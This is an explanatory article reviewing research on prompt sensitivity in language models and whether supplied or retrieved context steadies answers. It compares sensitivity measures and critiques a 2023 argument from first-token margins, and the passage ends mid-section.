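# Whether Retrieved Context Makes Language Model Answers Less Sensitive to Small Prompt Changes

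## What prompt sensitivity is and how it is measured with and without supplied text

A language model is a program that continues text. The prompt is the text it starts from, made up of a question and any accompanying instructions or documents. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when someone alters the prompt without changing what it asks. A model is sensitive if it answers "Khartoum" to one wording of a question and "Cairo" to another, or if a mistyped letter turns its correct answer into a wrong one. Such small changes to the prompt are called perturbations.

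Prompt sensitivity matters to anyone who relies on a model's answers, because people word the same question differently. It also matters to anyone who compares models, because a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) usually words each question only one way. In 2023, researchers argued that a model becomes less sensitive when it receives relevant text along with the question. Testing that claim requires measuring sensitivity with and without the text, and the result can depend on the measure used.

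### Tokens, probabilities and greedy decoding

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare or misspelt word may be several. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a made-up example, after the words "The Blue and White Niles meet at", "Khartoum" might have a probability of 0.60, "Sudan" 0.20, and all other tokens together 0.20. The top-two margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Here it is 3 as a ratio, or about 1.1 as the natural logarithm of that ratio.

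The software around the model then picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likely ones; a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding the same input should give the same output, so if two wordings get different answers, the wording caused the difference. A perturbation changes a greedy answer only if it changes which token is most likely at some step. Researchers who sample instead have to ask each question many times to estimate how much the answers vary by chance.

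### Answering with and without supplied text

In closed-book answering, the model has only the question and what it learned in training, while in open-book answering it also receives text. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is open-book answering in which a search component, the retriever, finds the documents in a collection most relevant to each question, and a language model, the generator, writes the answer from them. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, built a typical RAG system. Their retriever returned five documents per question, each cut to at most 100 words, and a generator of seven or eight billion parameters (small by current standards) answered by greedy decoding.

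Rewording a question can affect a retrieval-augmented system in two ways. The retriever may return different documents, and the generator may answer differently even from the same documents. Experimenters can separate these effects by keeping the documents fixed across all wordings of a question, so that any change in the answer comes from the generator. With re-retrieved documents, each wording triggers its own search, as it would in a working product. Some experiments use an oracle setting, which omits the retriever and gives the generator only documents known to be relevant. Perçin and colleagues treat this setting as an upper bound on what retrieval could achieve.

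### Kinds of small change

The table below shows one question under five kinds of perturbation. The original, the typo and the change of tone come from Perçin and colleagues; the other three rows are illustrations.

| Kind of change | The question as typed |
|---|---|
| None | when does the cannes film festival take place |
| Typo | when does the cannes film festival takr place |
| Synonym | when does the cannes film festival occur |
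| Paraphrase | what are the dates of the cannes film festival |
| Tone | When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held? |
| Formatting | Question: "when does the cannes film festival take place" |

Some published perturbations, unlike these, may change the meaning of the question. Perçin and colleagues also tried "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?", which they describe as introducing ambiguity. This wording arguably calls for a guess where the original called for a date, so it would be reasonable for a model to answer it differently.

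So the experimenter has to check that a rewording still asks the same thing. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked this more carefully than most. They had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information, and another model tested whether the paraphrase and the original logically implied each other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filter in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

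Measured sensitivity depends heavily on the kind of prompt change. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, perturbed six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest fall in accuracy that each kind of change caused. For Claude Opus 4.5, word-level changes such as typos and stray spaces lowered accuracy by up to 6.5 percentage points on average, and paraphrases by only 0.4. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing to paraphrases and 9.4 points to word-level changes, but 21.6 points when the researchers padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks and blank lines. Romanou and colleagues suspect that paraphrases do little harm partly because a language model wrote them, in the standardised phrasing that language models handle well. A study that tests only paraphrases could therefore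 reach the opposite conclusion about a model from one that tests only typos.

### Rewording closed-book questions

*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) shows how slight rewording affects a model's answers when it has no supplied text. The researchers took 11,469 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one document. Two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo, wrote nine rewordings of each question, and both models then answered all ten versions from memory. The researchers compared each answer with the dataset's reference answer.

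One of their examples asks which American actor played Newman in *Seinfeld* and also stars in *The Exes*. Llama correctly answered "Wayne Knight" to the original wording, but it answered a close rewording with "Jerry Seinfeld co-star", which describes Knight without naming him. In another example, the rewording corrected the answer. Asked "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?", the model replied "Sudan's confluence", but when "geographical location" replaced "city", it correctly answered Khartoum.

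Razavi and colleagues counted how many versions of each question a model answered correctly. The counts varied widely, from one version to all of them. A model that answered the original correctly tended to answer most of the rewordings correctly too, but one that got the original wrong most often answered just one rewording correctly. For some questions, both models failed the original wording but at least one answered another wording correctly.

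It was hard to predict which wordings would lead to wrong answers. When prompted to predict whether it could answer a given TriviaQA wording correctly, Llama was right 49% of the time, because it predicted success for nearly all of them. A text classifier trained for this task reached 66%.

### Measures of sensitivity

The simplest measure compares accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, before and after a perturbation. The absolute drop is the starting accuracy minus the accuracy after the perturbation, in percentage points. The relative drop divides that difference by the starting accuracy. *PromptRobust* (2023) introduced the relative drop as the "performance drop rate" because absolute drops are hard to compare between tasks and models with different starting accuracies.

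Accuracy is an average, though, and an average can stand still while its parts move. Three further measures follow each question through its wordings.

Consistency is the share of pairs of equivalent wordings that receive the same answer, right or wrong. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, defined it for fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...". A question with n wordings yields n(n−1)/2 pairs to compare. Because wrong answers count too, a dummy system in their comparison that always gave the most common answer for each type of fact scored 100% on consistency with an accuracy of 23.1%. BERT-large, an early language model, had an accuracy of 48.1% and a consistency of 61.1%. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*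 (2023) extended the measure to models with retrieval.

Ambiguity is the share of questions whose answer changes under at least one of the wordings tried, a definition that Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, borrowed from research on rival prediction models of equal accuracy. (It has nothing to do with whether the question itself is ambiguous.)

The strictest measure is the share of questions a model answers correctly under every wording. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large scored 29.5% on this measure, compared with 48.1% under a single wording.

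An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Six questions, three wordings each:

| Question | Correct answer | Original | With a typo | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| Author of *Middlemarch* | George Eliot | George Eliot | George Eliot | Jane Austen |
| City where the two Niles meet | Khartoum | Khartoum | Cairo | Khartoum |
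| Chemical symbol for tungsten | W | Tu | W | W |
| Longest river in France | Loire | Seine | Seine | Seine |
| Largest moon of Saturn | Titan | Europa | Rhea | Europa |
| Accuracy | | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Accuracy is 50% in every column, so the absolute and relative drops are both zero. The answer changes at least once for four of the six questions, an ambiguity of 67%. Of the eighteen pairs of wordings, ten agree, a consistency of 56%. The model answers only the Australia question correctly under all three wordings, so the share correct under every wording is 17%. The France question adds to consistency although the model never answers it correctly. The answer to the Saturn question changes but is always wrong, so it adds to ambiguity, and a researcher who recorded only right and wrong would miss the change.

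Ambiguity and the share correct under every wording also depend on the number of wordings. With the first two columns alone, they would be 50% and 33%. Adding wordings can never reduce ambiguity or increase the share correct under every wording, so a study with twelve wordings will tend to report worse figures than a study with three for the same model. Consistency is an average over pairs, so adding wordings does not systematically raise or lower it.

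Real models behave much like the invented one. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 of them closed-book with greedy decoding. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 38.3% in the original wording and nearly the same, 37.4%, on average across wordings, but it answered only 25.0% of questions correctly under every wording and 49.2% under at least one. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the corresponding figures were 76.3%, 73.7%, 58.5% and 85.7%.

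Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, is the most extreme case. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA was 16.9% both with the original wording and when the researchers took the most common verdict across wordings, but the two verdicts differed for 23% of the questions. The flip rates that Faghih and colleagues report imply that about 5.7% of all questions went from correct to not correct and about 5.7% went the other way, so accuracy did not change. The remaining 12% or so moved between a wrong answer and no attempt at an answer, which does not affect accuracy.

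Accuracy with supplied text can reveal equally little about prompt sensitivity. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a three-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about the same on original questions, on paraphrases, and on paraphrases with the documents held fixed.

### Absolute and relative drops from different starting points

Supplied text usually raises accuracy, so closed-book and open-book answering nearly always start from different accuracy levels. For example, a perturbation might lower closed-book accuracy from 20% to 18% and open-book accuracy from 55% to 45%.

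| | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 20%, 18% | 55%, 45% |
| Absolute drop | 2 points | 10 points |
| Relative drop | 10% | 18% |
| Relative rise in errors | 2.5% | 22% |

Open-book answering is less steady by every measure, but the difference is a factor of five, somewhat under two, or nearly nine, depending on the measure. The absolute drop makes a condition with low initial accuracy look steadier. Closed-book accuracy started at 20%, so it could not have fallen by more than 20 points. The relative drop adjusts for starting accuracy, but when that accuracy is near zero, losing a handful of questions produces a large relative drop.

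Absolute and relative drops in accuracy can rank the two conditions differently. If closed-book accuracy falls from 20% to 16% and open-book accuracy from 55% to 47%, closed-book is steadier in absolute terms (a drop of 4 points against 8), but open-book is steadier in relative terms (about 15% against 20%). *Out of Style* (2025), a study of RAG systems, shows the same reversal between two datasets when questions are rewritten in a different register. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on PopQA fell from 0.627 to 0.525, a relative drop of 16%. On MS MARCO the relative drop was larger, at 26%, but accuracy started at only 0.146, so the absolute drop was under 4 points, compared with 10 on PopQA.

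*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) criticizes averaging relative drops over individual examples. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of minus 700%, so a few large improvements can outweigh many losses in the average. The relative drop is also undefined when a score rises from zero, and many questions in closed-book tests start at zero.

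Neither kind of drop shows how many answers flipped between correct and incorrect. In the 20%-to-18% case, over 100 questions, the model may have lost 12 correct answers and gained 10, for 22 flips. In the 55%-to-45% case, it may have lost 10 and gained none. Open-book answering would then have the larger drop on both measures but fewer than half as many flips. It seems best to report both accuracies, so that readers can compute either drop, alongside a question-by-question measure.

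### Irrelevant text and hidden flips

A gap between accuracy and individual answers also appears when only the text around the question changes. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed irrelevant text before benchmark questions. Their main version was about 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words made of random letters. They used ten such texts and tested eight models, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. To estimate the chance of a correct answer under each condition, they sampled twenty answers to each question without the text and twenty with it (two per text), at temperature 1.

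From the change in that chance they computed two measures. Instability is the average size of the change over all questions, ignoring its direction. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the tenth of questions that suffered most. Twenty answers are few enough for luck to produce some apparent change by itself, so the researchers repeatedly split up the answers given without the text, measured the "change" between these identical conditions, and subtracted it. Some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, in percentage points after the first column:

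| Model | Accuracy without the text (%) | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20, no reasoning | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The Grok row is the clearest example. Overall accuracy moved by only 0.1 points because gains on other questions offset an average loss of 21 points on the worst-hit 10%. For Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the worst-hit 10% lost 53 points.

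The supplied text affected different questions for different models. On MMLU-Pro, the changes had an average correlation of 0.00 between pairs of models, so they were not simply due to some questions being unstable for every model. Results tended to change more on questions where a model's answers already varied without the text (a rank correlation of 0.21 in the more careful of two estimates), but that variation did not predict whether the text would help or hurt. This gives some support to the idea that more confident models are more stable, but the correlation is modest.

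Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had a measurable effect. Random web pages and a history of unrelated questions and answers also produced instability, so the effect does not depend on gibberish. Prompting gpt-4.1 to reason step by step before answering reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4.

Zhang and colleagues did not reword any questions, so their experiment cannot establish whether supplied text makes a model less sensitive to rewording. It does show that irrelevant text, which a retriever will sometimes return, is itself a perturbation, and that a test measuring only accuracy could easily fail to detect the effect.

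### Whether strict scoring inflates the figures

All of these measures need a person or program to judge whether an answer is correct or whether two answers are the same. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much reported sensitivity comes from doing this badly. A scoring program that looks for an exact string will mark "the Big Apple" wrong if the answer key has "New York City". If one wording of the prompt elicits the first name and another elicits the second, the program records a flip even though the model gave the same answer twice. Another common method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options without having it write an answer, and the most probable option can differ from what the model would have written.

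They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the content of the task. They scored the results first with traditional methods and then with a second language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under traditional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. On mathematics problems, where the traditional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results, which fits the diagnosis.

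The objection is sound, and it probably discredits the most dramatic figures in the older literature. But the standard deviation of accuracy, like the accuracy drop, is based on averages, so it misses changes to individual answers that cancel out. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to fifty questions per benchmark under all twelve templates, and the verdict was the same across templates for 73% of the questions. They take this as evidence of stability, but it also means that for 27% of the questions, the template affected whether the answer was correct. On GPQA the figure was 48%. Two different wrong answers count as the same verdict, so the share of questions whose answer changed could be higher, but not lower.

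Faghih and colleagues designed their study to address the objection. On the factual benchmarks, four models judged each answer, and a verdict counted only if at least three agreed, including the two stronger models. Flips still occurred under this rule.

A model acting as judge has a prompt too. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that handing the scoring to a judge may move the sensitivity elsewhere without removing it, and that researchers should measure how much the judge contributes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gives a small example in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent sets of instructions on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. Ten questions are very few, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking an answer against a key. On the easier task, Hua and colleagues got almost identical accuracies from two different judges.

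String matching could also make open-book answers look steadier than closed-book answers, even when both give the same facts. Perçin and colleagues score an answer as correct if it contains the expected string, so that results do not depend on the judge. A model given a relevant document can copy a name or date in the form the document uses, which will often be the form in the answer key. A closed-book model has no document to copy from, so the form of its answer may change from one prompt wording to the next.

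## The 2023 argument that supplied text steadies answers, and the experiment behind it

Kokaia, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Writing your own book*, argued that a model's answers are more robust to small prompt changes when it is given text to consult (open-book) than when it is not (closed-book). They gave this robustness as a key reason for supplying text, though their paper is mainly about getting better answers from a small model by having it write its own background text. The work came from the IKEA company Ingka and KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists it only as a preprint.

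### The argument in four steps

The argument takes up about a paragraph of the paper. As premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Supplied text widens the top-two margin at the first token of the answer.
2. A small change to the prompt shifts the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. The wider the margin, the less often such a shift changes which token is most likely.
3. The model computes each token from the ones before it, so a changed early token can change everything that follows.
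4. Therefore open-book answers change less than closed-book answers under small changes to the prompt.

Premise 2 depends on both the margin and the strength of the perturbation. Let *m* be the top-two margin, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the top token's probability and the runner-up's, and let *d* be the amount by which a perturbation lowers *m*. Under greedy decoding, the model switches to the runner-up when *d* is greater than *m*. Suppose a typo halves the ratio, so that *d* is about 0.7. If the ratio was 3, it falls to 1.5 and the model still picks the same token. If it was 1.4, it falls to 0.7 and the model picks the runner-up.

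Now suppose that supplied text raises the ratio from 3 to 4 but also makes the model more sensitive to typos, so that the same typo divides the ratio by five. The open-book ratio falls to 0.8 and the answer changes, although the closed-book answer would have stayed the same. A wider margin helps only if supplied text increases the effect of perturbations by less than it widens the margin.

Supplied text might well weaken that effect if the documents stay fixed, because a question that follows a long document is a small part of the prompt, and a typo in it leaves the document unchanged. But if the system retrieves documents again for the mistyped question, one wrong letter can replace several paragraphs of the prompt.

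The premises also establish little about later tokens. A perturbation could change any token in a forty-token answer, but the margin at the first token applies only to that token.

### The unpublished T5 experiment

The first evidence for premise 1 was an experiment by Jiang and others on T5, an early language model from Google. Kokaia and colleagues describe the experiment as "yet to be published" and leave it out of their reference list, and it seems not to have been published since. Jiang is presumably Yutong Jiang, the second author of *Writing your own book*.

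Jiang's group asked T5 the same question with and without context and found a larger gap between the top two candidates for the first token when the model had the context. Kokaia and colleagues do not give the size of the gap, the number of questions or the source of the context. They also do not mention any rewording of the questions, so the experiment as they describe it bears only on premise 1. The missing paper matters little, because Kokaia and colleagues repeated the measurement on another model.

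### A model that writes its own context

That model was T0_3B, a T5-based model with about three billion parameters. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced the T0 models and stressed the importance of training on many diverse prompts. A model trained this way may be less sensitive to wording than most, which would leave less for supplied text to improve.

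Kokaia and colleagues put together 1,475 open-ended general-knowledge questions, such as "What caused the French Revolution?", and recorded T0_3B's closed-book answers. They then built a context for each question by a method they call Tree-Search. As the model wrote an answer, they split it into branches at uncertain positions, where the ratio between the top tokens' probabilities was below 1.4, and continued each branch with a different token. They allowed each answer to branch up to three times and capped the tree at 20 branches. They removed duplicate text, joined the remaining outputs, and gave the model the question again with this text above it.

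This procedure offers a reason to expect steadier answers that is unrelated to margins. In a made-up example, the model gives "Khartoum" a probability of 0.40 and "Cairo" 0.35, and a typo in the question reverses the two, which changes the closed-book answer. The tree branches at that position with or without the typo, so both cities appear in the context each time, and on its second attempt the model may well choose the same city for both wordings. Kokaia and colleagues expected much the same, that differently worded questions should produce similar trees, from which the model should pick the same best answer. But the tree can leave out even the model's greedy answer, as it did when they prompted the model to describe the features of a dog.

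Su, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering*, had already used context that a model wrote for itself. Their 530-billion-parameter model wrote several passages about each question, answered from each passage separately, and returned the most common answer. On TriviaQA, the share of answers that exactly matched the key rose from 55.3% to 68.6%, close to a retrieval system's 68.0%. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it rose from 23.0% to 42.0%, compared with 44.5% for the same retrieval system.

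Su and colleagues warned that passages written by a model can contain false statements, and that an answer based only on such a passage is likely to be wrong. They used a vote to address this, and in one comparison, using several passages raised accuracy from 36.3% to 45.7%. Kokaia and colleagues put all the branches into one context without a vote, so a false branch could end up directly in the answer.

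Su and colleagues also call their method closed-book, because no outside text enters it, whereas Kokaia and colleagues call theirs open-book. Both labels are defensible, but the difference matters when applying the result to RAG. A retrieved document can give a model a fact it never learned, while text the model generates can only draw on what it has already learned, including its mistakes. The T0_3B experiment therefore supports a claim about retrieved text only by analogy.

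### First-token odds with and without the context

Kokaia and colleagues compared the odds between the two most likely first tokens across their questions. With the self-written context, the distribution of these odds was flatter, and more questions had high odds. They concluded that the model was more certain and "therefore also more robust to small changes in the prompt".

The measurement supports premise 1 for this model. The rest of the conclusion is an inference, because the comparison did not involve changing the questions. Answers flip where the odds are close to 1, so the number of questions there matters more than the fat tail. For example, five invented questions might have closed-book odds of 1.2, 1.6, 2.5, 3 and 4, and open-book odds of 1.2, 1.6, 2.5, 30 and 80. The average rises from about 2.5 to 23, yet a typo that halves the odds flips the answers to the first two questions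 in both conditions. A flatter curve probably means fewer questions near 1, but Kokaia and colleagues do not state how many there were.

The higher odds may also come partly from copying. Tokens in the supplied text tend to become likelier in the output, an effect called contextual entrainment. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures it as the rise in a token's log-probability when the context precedes the question, and hypothesises that the average rise is positive for every token in the context. In the T0_3B experiment, the context consisted of the model's own candidate answers, so the prompt already contained likely opening words. Copying could still steady an answer if the copied text stayed the same across wordings, but here it could change because each altered question produced a new tree.

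The first token can also be a poor guide to the rest of the answer. T0_3B's closed-book answer to "What makes a work of literature timeless?" begins with "It" and its open-book answer with "The", and neither word does much to limit what follows. Newer models give more extreme examples. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), Gemma4-31B-it put 99.5% of the probability on its preferred first token and Qwen3.6-27B put 97.4%. Yet forcing models to open with the twentieth most likely token changed correctness by at most 6.3 percentage points, the figure for Qwen. A changed first token may still alter the wording of everything that follows, but a near-certain first token is little evidence that the final answer is secure.

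The researchers report no direct test of whether wide margins make answers steadier. They could have altered each question, recorded whether the answer changed, and checked whether answers to wide-margin questions changed less often.

### Which answer the judge preferred

To compare the answers themselves, Kokaia and colleagues used GPT-3.5 (the version called text-davinci-003) as a judge. It received each question with the closed-book and open-book answers and chose the more informative one, or declared them very similar. It did the same for accuracy, coherence and what the researchers call consistency. To reduce bias they also asked the opposite question, such as which answer was *least* informative, and averaged the two results. The results for trees of at most 20 branches, with the range that the reported uncertainties imply in brackets:

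| Criterion | Closed-book better (%) | Open-book better (%) | Same or similar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 8.4 (7.0 to 9.4) | 53.3 (35.5 to 74.3) | 38.3 (26.6 to 51.7) |
| Accurate | 12.5 (10.7 to 13.8) | 31.2 (24.1 to 39.4) | 56.3 (40.2 to 74.1) |
| Coherent | 11.9 (10.8 to 13.4) | 29.6 (22.2 to 38.3) | 58.5 (28.6 to 91.2) |
| Consistent | 14.1 (11.4 to 17.3) | 26.4 (18.6 to 33.8) | 59.5 (45.3 to 76.2) |

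The judge preferred the open-book answer about six times as often as the closed-book answer for informativeness and two and a half times as often for accuracy. The judge had no answer key, so the accuracy figure reflects only its opinion.

The more informative answers were not always better. Asked about Martin Luther King Jr.'s major accomplishments, the model first replied only that he was a civil rights leader and activist. With its own context, it mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize and his efforts to end segregation, but it also repeated itself, broke off mid-sentence and gave his age at death as 50 (he was 39). Kokaia and colleagues acknowledge that the crude pasting carried errors into the answers and that the model had difficulty filtering out false details.

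The uncertainties are strangely large. With 1,475 questions, chance alone would give a share of 53% a standard error of about 1.3 points, but the reported range is roughly 36% to 74%. One possible explanation is that the judge was itself sensitive to wording, and its verdicts depended on whether it was asked for the most or the least informative answer.

Kokaia and colleagues cite Huang, Kwak and An (2023), *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, as evidence that their judge, GPT-3.5, annotates text about as well as people do. That study tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT on recognising implicit hate speech. ChatGPT labelled 636 of 795 tweets (80%) hateful. Human annotators had already labelled all of them hateful, so a program that always answered "hateful" would have scored 100%. Huang and colleagues also print a case in which ChatGPT gave three different verdicts on the same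 tweet (unclear, yes and no). The study is therefore weak support for using GPT-3.5 to judge general-knowledge answers, though it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 judged them badly.

### Typos, synonyms and rephrased questions

Kokaia and colleagues then made two altered versions of the questions, one with typos, grammatical errors or synonyms and the other rephrased. They repeated the procedure, including the tree, for each altered question, and the judge compared the answers against the *original* question. They reasoned that if the method made the model more robust, the open-book answers should be preferred over the closed-book ones more often than they had been on the unaltered questions. The next table shows the change in the share of questions for which the judge preferred the open-book answer, by maximum number of branches.

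| Criterion | Alteration | 20 branches (%) | 50 branches (%) | 100 branches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Typos, grammar, synonyms | −12.0 ± 8.5 | −1.8 ± 1.3 | 0.8 ± 0.6 |
| Informative | Rephrasing | −3.2 ± 2.6 | 1.7 ± 1.1 | 9.1 ± 7.1 |
| Consistent | Typos, grammar, synonyms | 8.5 ± 3.5 | 15.2 ± 5.9 | 25.1 ± 10.3 |
| Consistent | Rephrasing | 9.6 ± 3.5 | 8.8 ± 4.3 | 36.2 ± 16.0 |
| Accurate | Typos, grammar, synonyms | 3.5 ± 1.5 | 8.7 ± 4.2 | 13.4 ± 6.2 |
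| Accurate | Rephrasing | 11.5 ± 5.2 | 13.0 ± 6.1 | 8.1 ± 4.2 |
| Coherent | Typos, grammar, synonyms | −1.7 ± 0.8 | 4.0 ± 2.1 | 13.0 ± 7.4 |
| Coherent | Rephrasing | 7.1 ± 3.7 | 10.1 ± 5.3 | 15.2 ± 8.3 |

It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or percentages of the earlier share. The largest, 36.2, would raise the open-book share from 26.4% to 62.6% if it means percentage points, but only to 36.0% if it means a relative increase.

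The main difficulty is that the judge never compared answers to different wordings of the same question. It reported which of two answers was better, and that can give a completely different result from a measure of steadiness. If typos changed no answers, closed-book or open-book, the model would be perfectly steady, but every entry in the 20-branch column would be zero, apart from noise in the judging. If typos changed every open-book answer from one good answer to a different good one, and made the closed-book answers worse, the table would show large gains even though every open-book answer had changed. A reader cannot calculate consistency, ambiguity, or the accuracy drop for either condition from the table.

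Kokaia and colleagues call an answer "consistent" if it fits the question, whether or not it is correct. They take the large gains on this criterion as a further sign of robustness, which makes some sense, since a model that misreads a mistyped question will give an answer that does not fit the original. But the label could mislead, because a model's answers can fit the question under every wording and still differ each time.

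The results for unaltered questions cover only trees of up to 20 branches, so the gains at 50 and 100 branches seem to combine the effects of altering the question and enlarging the tree. Kokaia and colleagues suggest that an altered question pushes the model away from the correct answer, and that a large enough tree still finds it. That may be right, but a larger tree could equally improve answers to the unaltered questions. Running those questions with 50 and 100 branches would have separated the two effects.

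Only the 20-branch column allows a like-for-like comparison, and its results are mixed. Under both kinds of alteration, open-book answers did better on accuracy and relevance to the question but worse on informativeness. On coherence, they did better under one kind and worse under the other.

The evidence that robustness grows with tree size is also less consistent than the paper suggests. Six of the eight rows rise steadily, but accuracy under rephrasing, the criterion most users would care about, goes from 11.5 to 13.0 and then down to 8.1, with uncertainties wide enough that there may be no trend in either direction. Every gain in the table is less than three times its stated uncertainty. The uncertainties are also odd because they shrink and grow with the figures beside them, from 8.5 down to 0.6 within a single row. Sampling error would depend mainly on the number of questions, which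 presumably stayed the same.

The researchers substituted synonyms whether or not the new word changed the meaning of the question. A model may therefore have lost marks for answering an altered question as written.

### Points in the argument's favour

Because T0_3B wrote the context itself, no outside facts entered the open-book condition, so the gains Kokaia and colleagues found must come from how the model used information it already had. This is an advantage over most tests with retrieved documents. If a retrieved page states the answer, that new information may steady the model's answers, and this effect is hard to separate from any effect of having text in the prompt.

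The researchers built a new tree for each wording of a question, although they could have built one context from the original question and reused it. This made the test harder, because an alteration could also affect the context, much as a typo can affect a search. Given that difficulty, the accuracy gains with 20 branches (3.5 ± 1.5 for typos and similar changes, 11.5 ± 5.2 for rephrasing) are modest evidence that the open-book answers held up better than the closed-book ones. The researchers also remark that the greedy answer often differed after an alteration, but they don't report how often.

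More recent evidence suggests that text a model writes before answering can steady its answers. When Zhang and colleagues prompted gpt-4.1 to reason step by step, irrelevant text disturbed its results less on other benchmarks as well as on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, instability fell from 5.6 to 2.3 points and worst-tail degradation from 22.7 to 3.7. On SimpleQA, where the model has to recall facts, the figures fell from 3.1 to 1.7 and from 11.8 to 7.6. These results support Kokaia and colleagues only indirectly, because reasoning written for one question differs from a set of alternative answers, and the wording of the questions stayed fixed.

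## Whether supplied text widens the gap between the top two tokens

Kokaia and colleagues found higher first-token odds in one small model when it read its own candidate answers. Their argument depends on the same being true for other models and for retrieved documents. Later researchers have compared the confidence of larger models with and without documents, but mostly with measures that are related to the gap between the top two tokens and can change independently of it.

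### When a perturbation changes the top token

A language model first gives every token a score, called a logit. A formula called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities: the probability of a token with logit z is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary. That sum is the same for every token, so it cancels out of the ratio between two probabilities:

p₁ / p₂ = e^(z₁ − z₂), and therefore ln(p₁ / p₂) = z₁ − z₂

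The top-two margin, measured as a log ratio, is therefore the difference between two logits.

Suppose a perturbation adds a to the top token's logit and b to the runner-up's. The margin between them, originally z₁ − z₂, then falls by b − a, so the runner-up overtakes if b − a is greater than z₁ − z₂. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) applies the same rule to every competing token, so the top token changes if and only if some competitor gains on it by more than the gap between them.

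Here is the condition applied to two invented cases, with a perturbation that shifts the difference by 0.5 towards the runner-up:

| | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top token | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Probability of the runner-up | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Ratio | 1.14 | 17 |
| Margin in logits | 0.13 | 2.83 |
| Margin after the shift | −0.37 | 2.33 |
| Does the top token change? | Yes | No |

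The example assumes that the perturbation shifts the logits equally with and without the supplied text. The margins here are so far apart that the open-book answer would stay the same even if the shift were five times larger with the text, but it might change if the text had widened the margin only slightly. Checking this assumption would require the logits for at least two wordings of each question, with and without the text, and studies of confidence usually record only one wording.

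### Answer likelihood with relevant documents

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) tested three fairly recent open models on 200 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA (questions about obscure people and things), and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning).

For each question, a retriever found 20 passages in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens. GPT-5 then picked the relevant passages, which supported the correct answer, and the distracting ones, which resembled the question but did not help answer it. The researchers used passages retrieved for a different question as random documents. For a question about who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967, the relevant passage named Jimi Hendrix, the distracting one discussed the festival without mentioning him,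 and the random one was about the casting of films in 1961.

Yeh and Li measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer. They compared this average with and without relevant documents, using only questions the model answered correctly both ways. The table gives the t-statistic for each comparison. A positive value means the likelihood was higher with the documents, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant rise.

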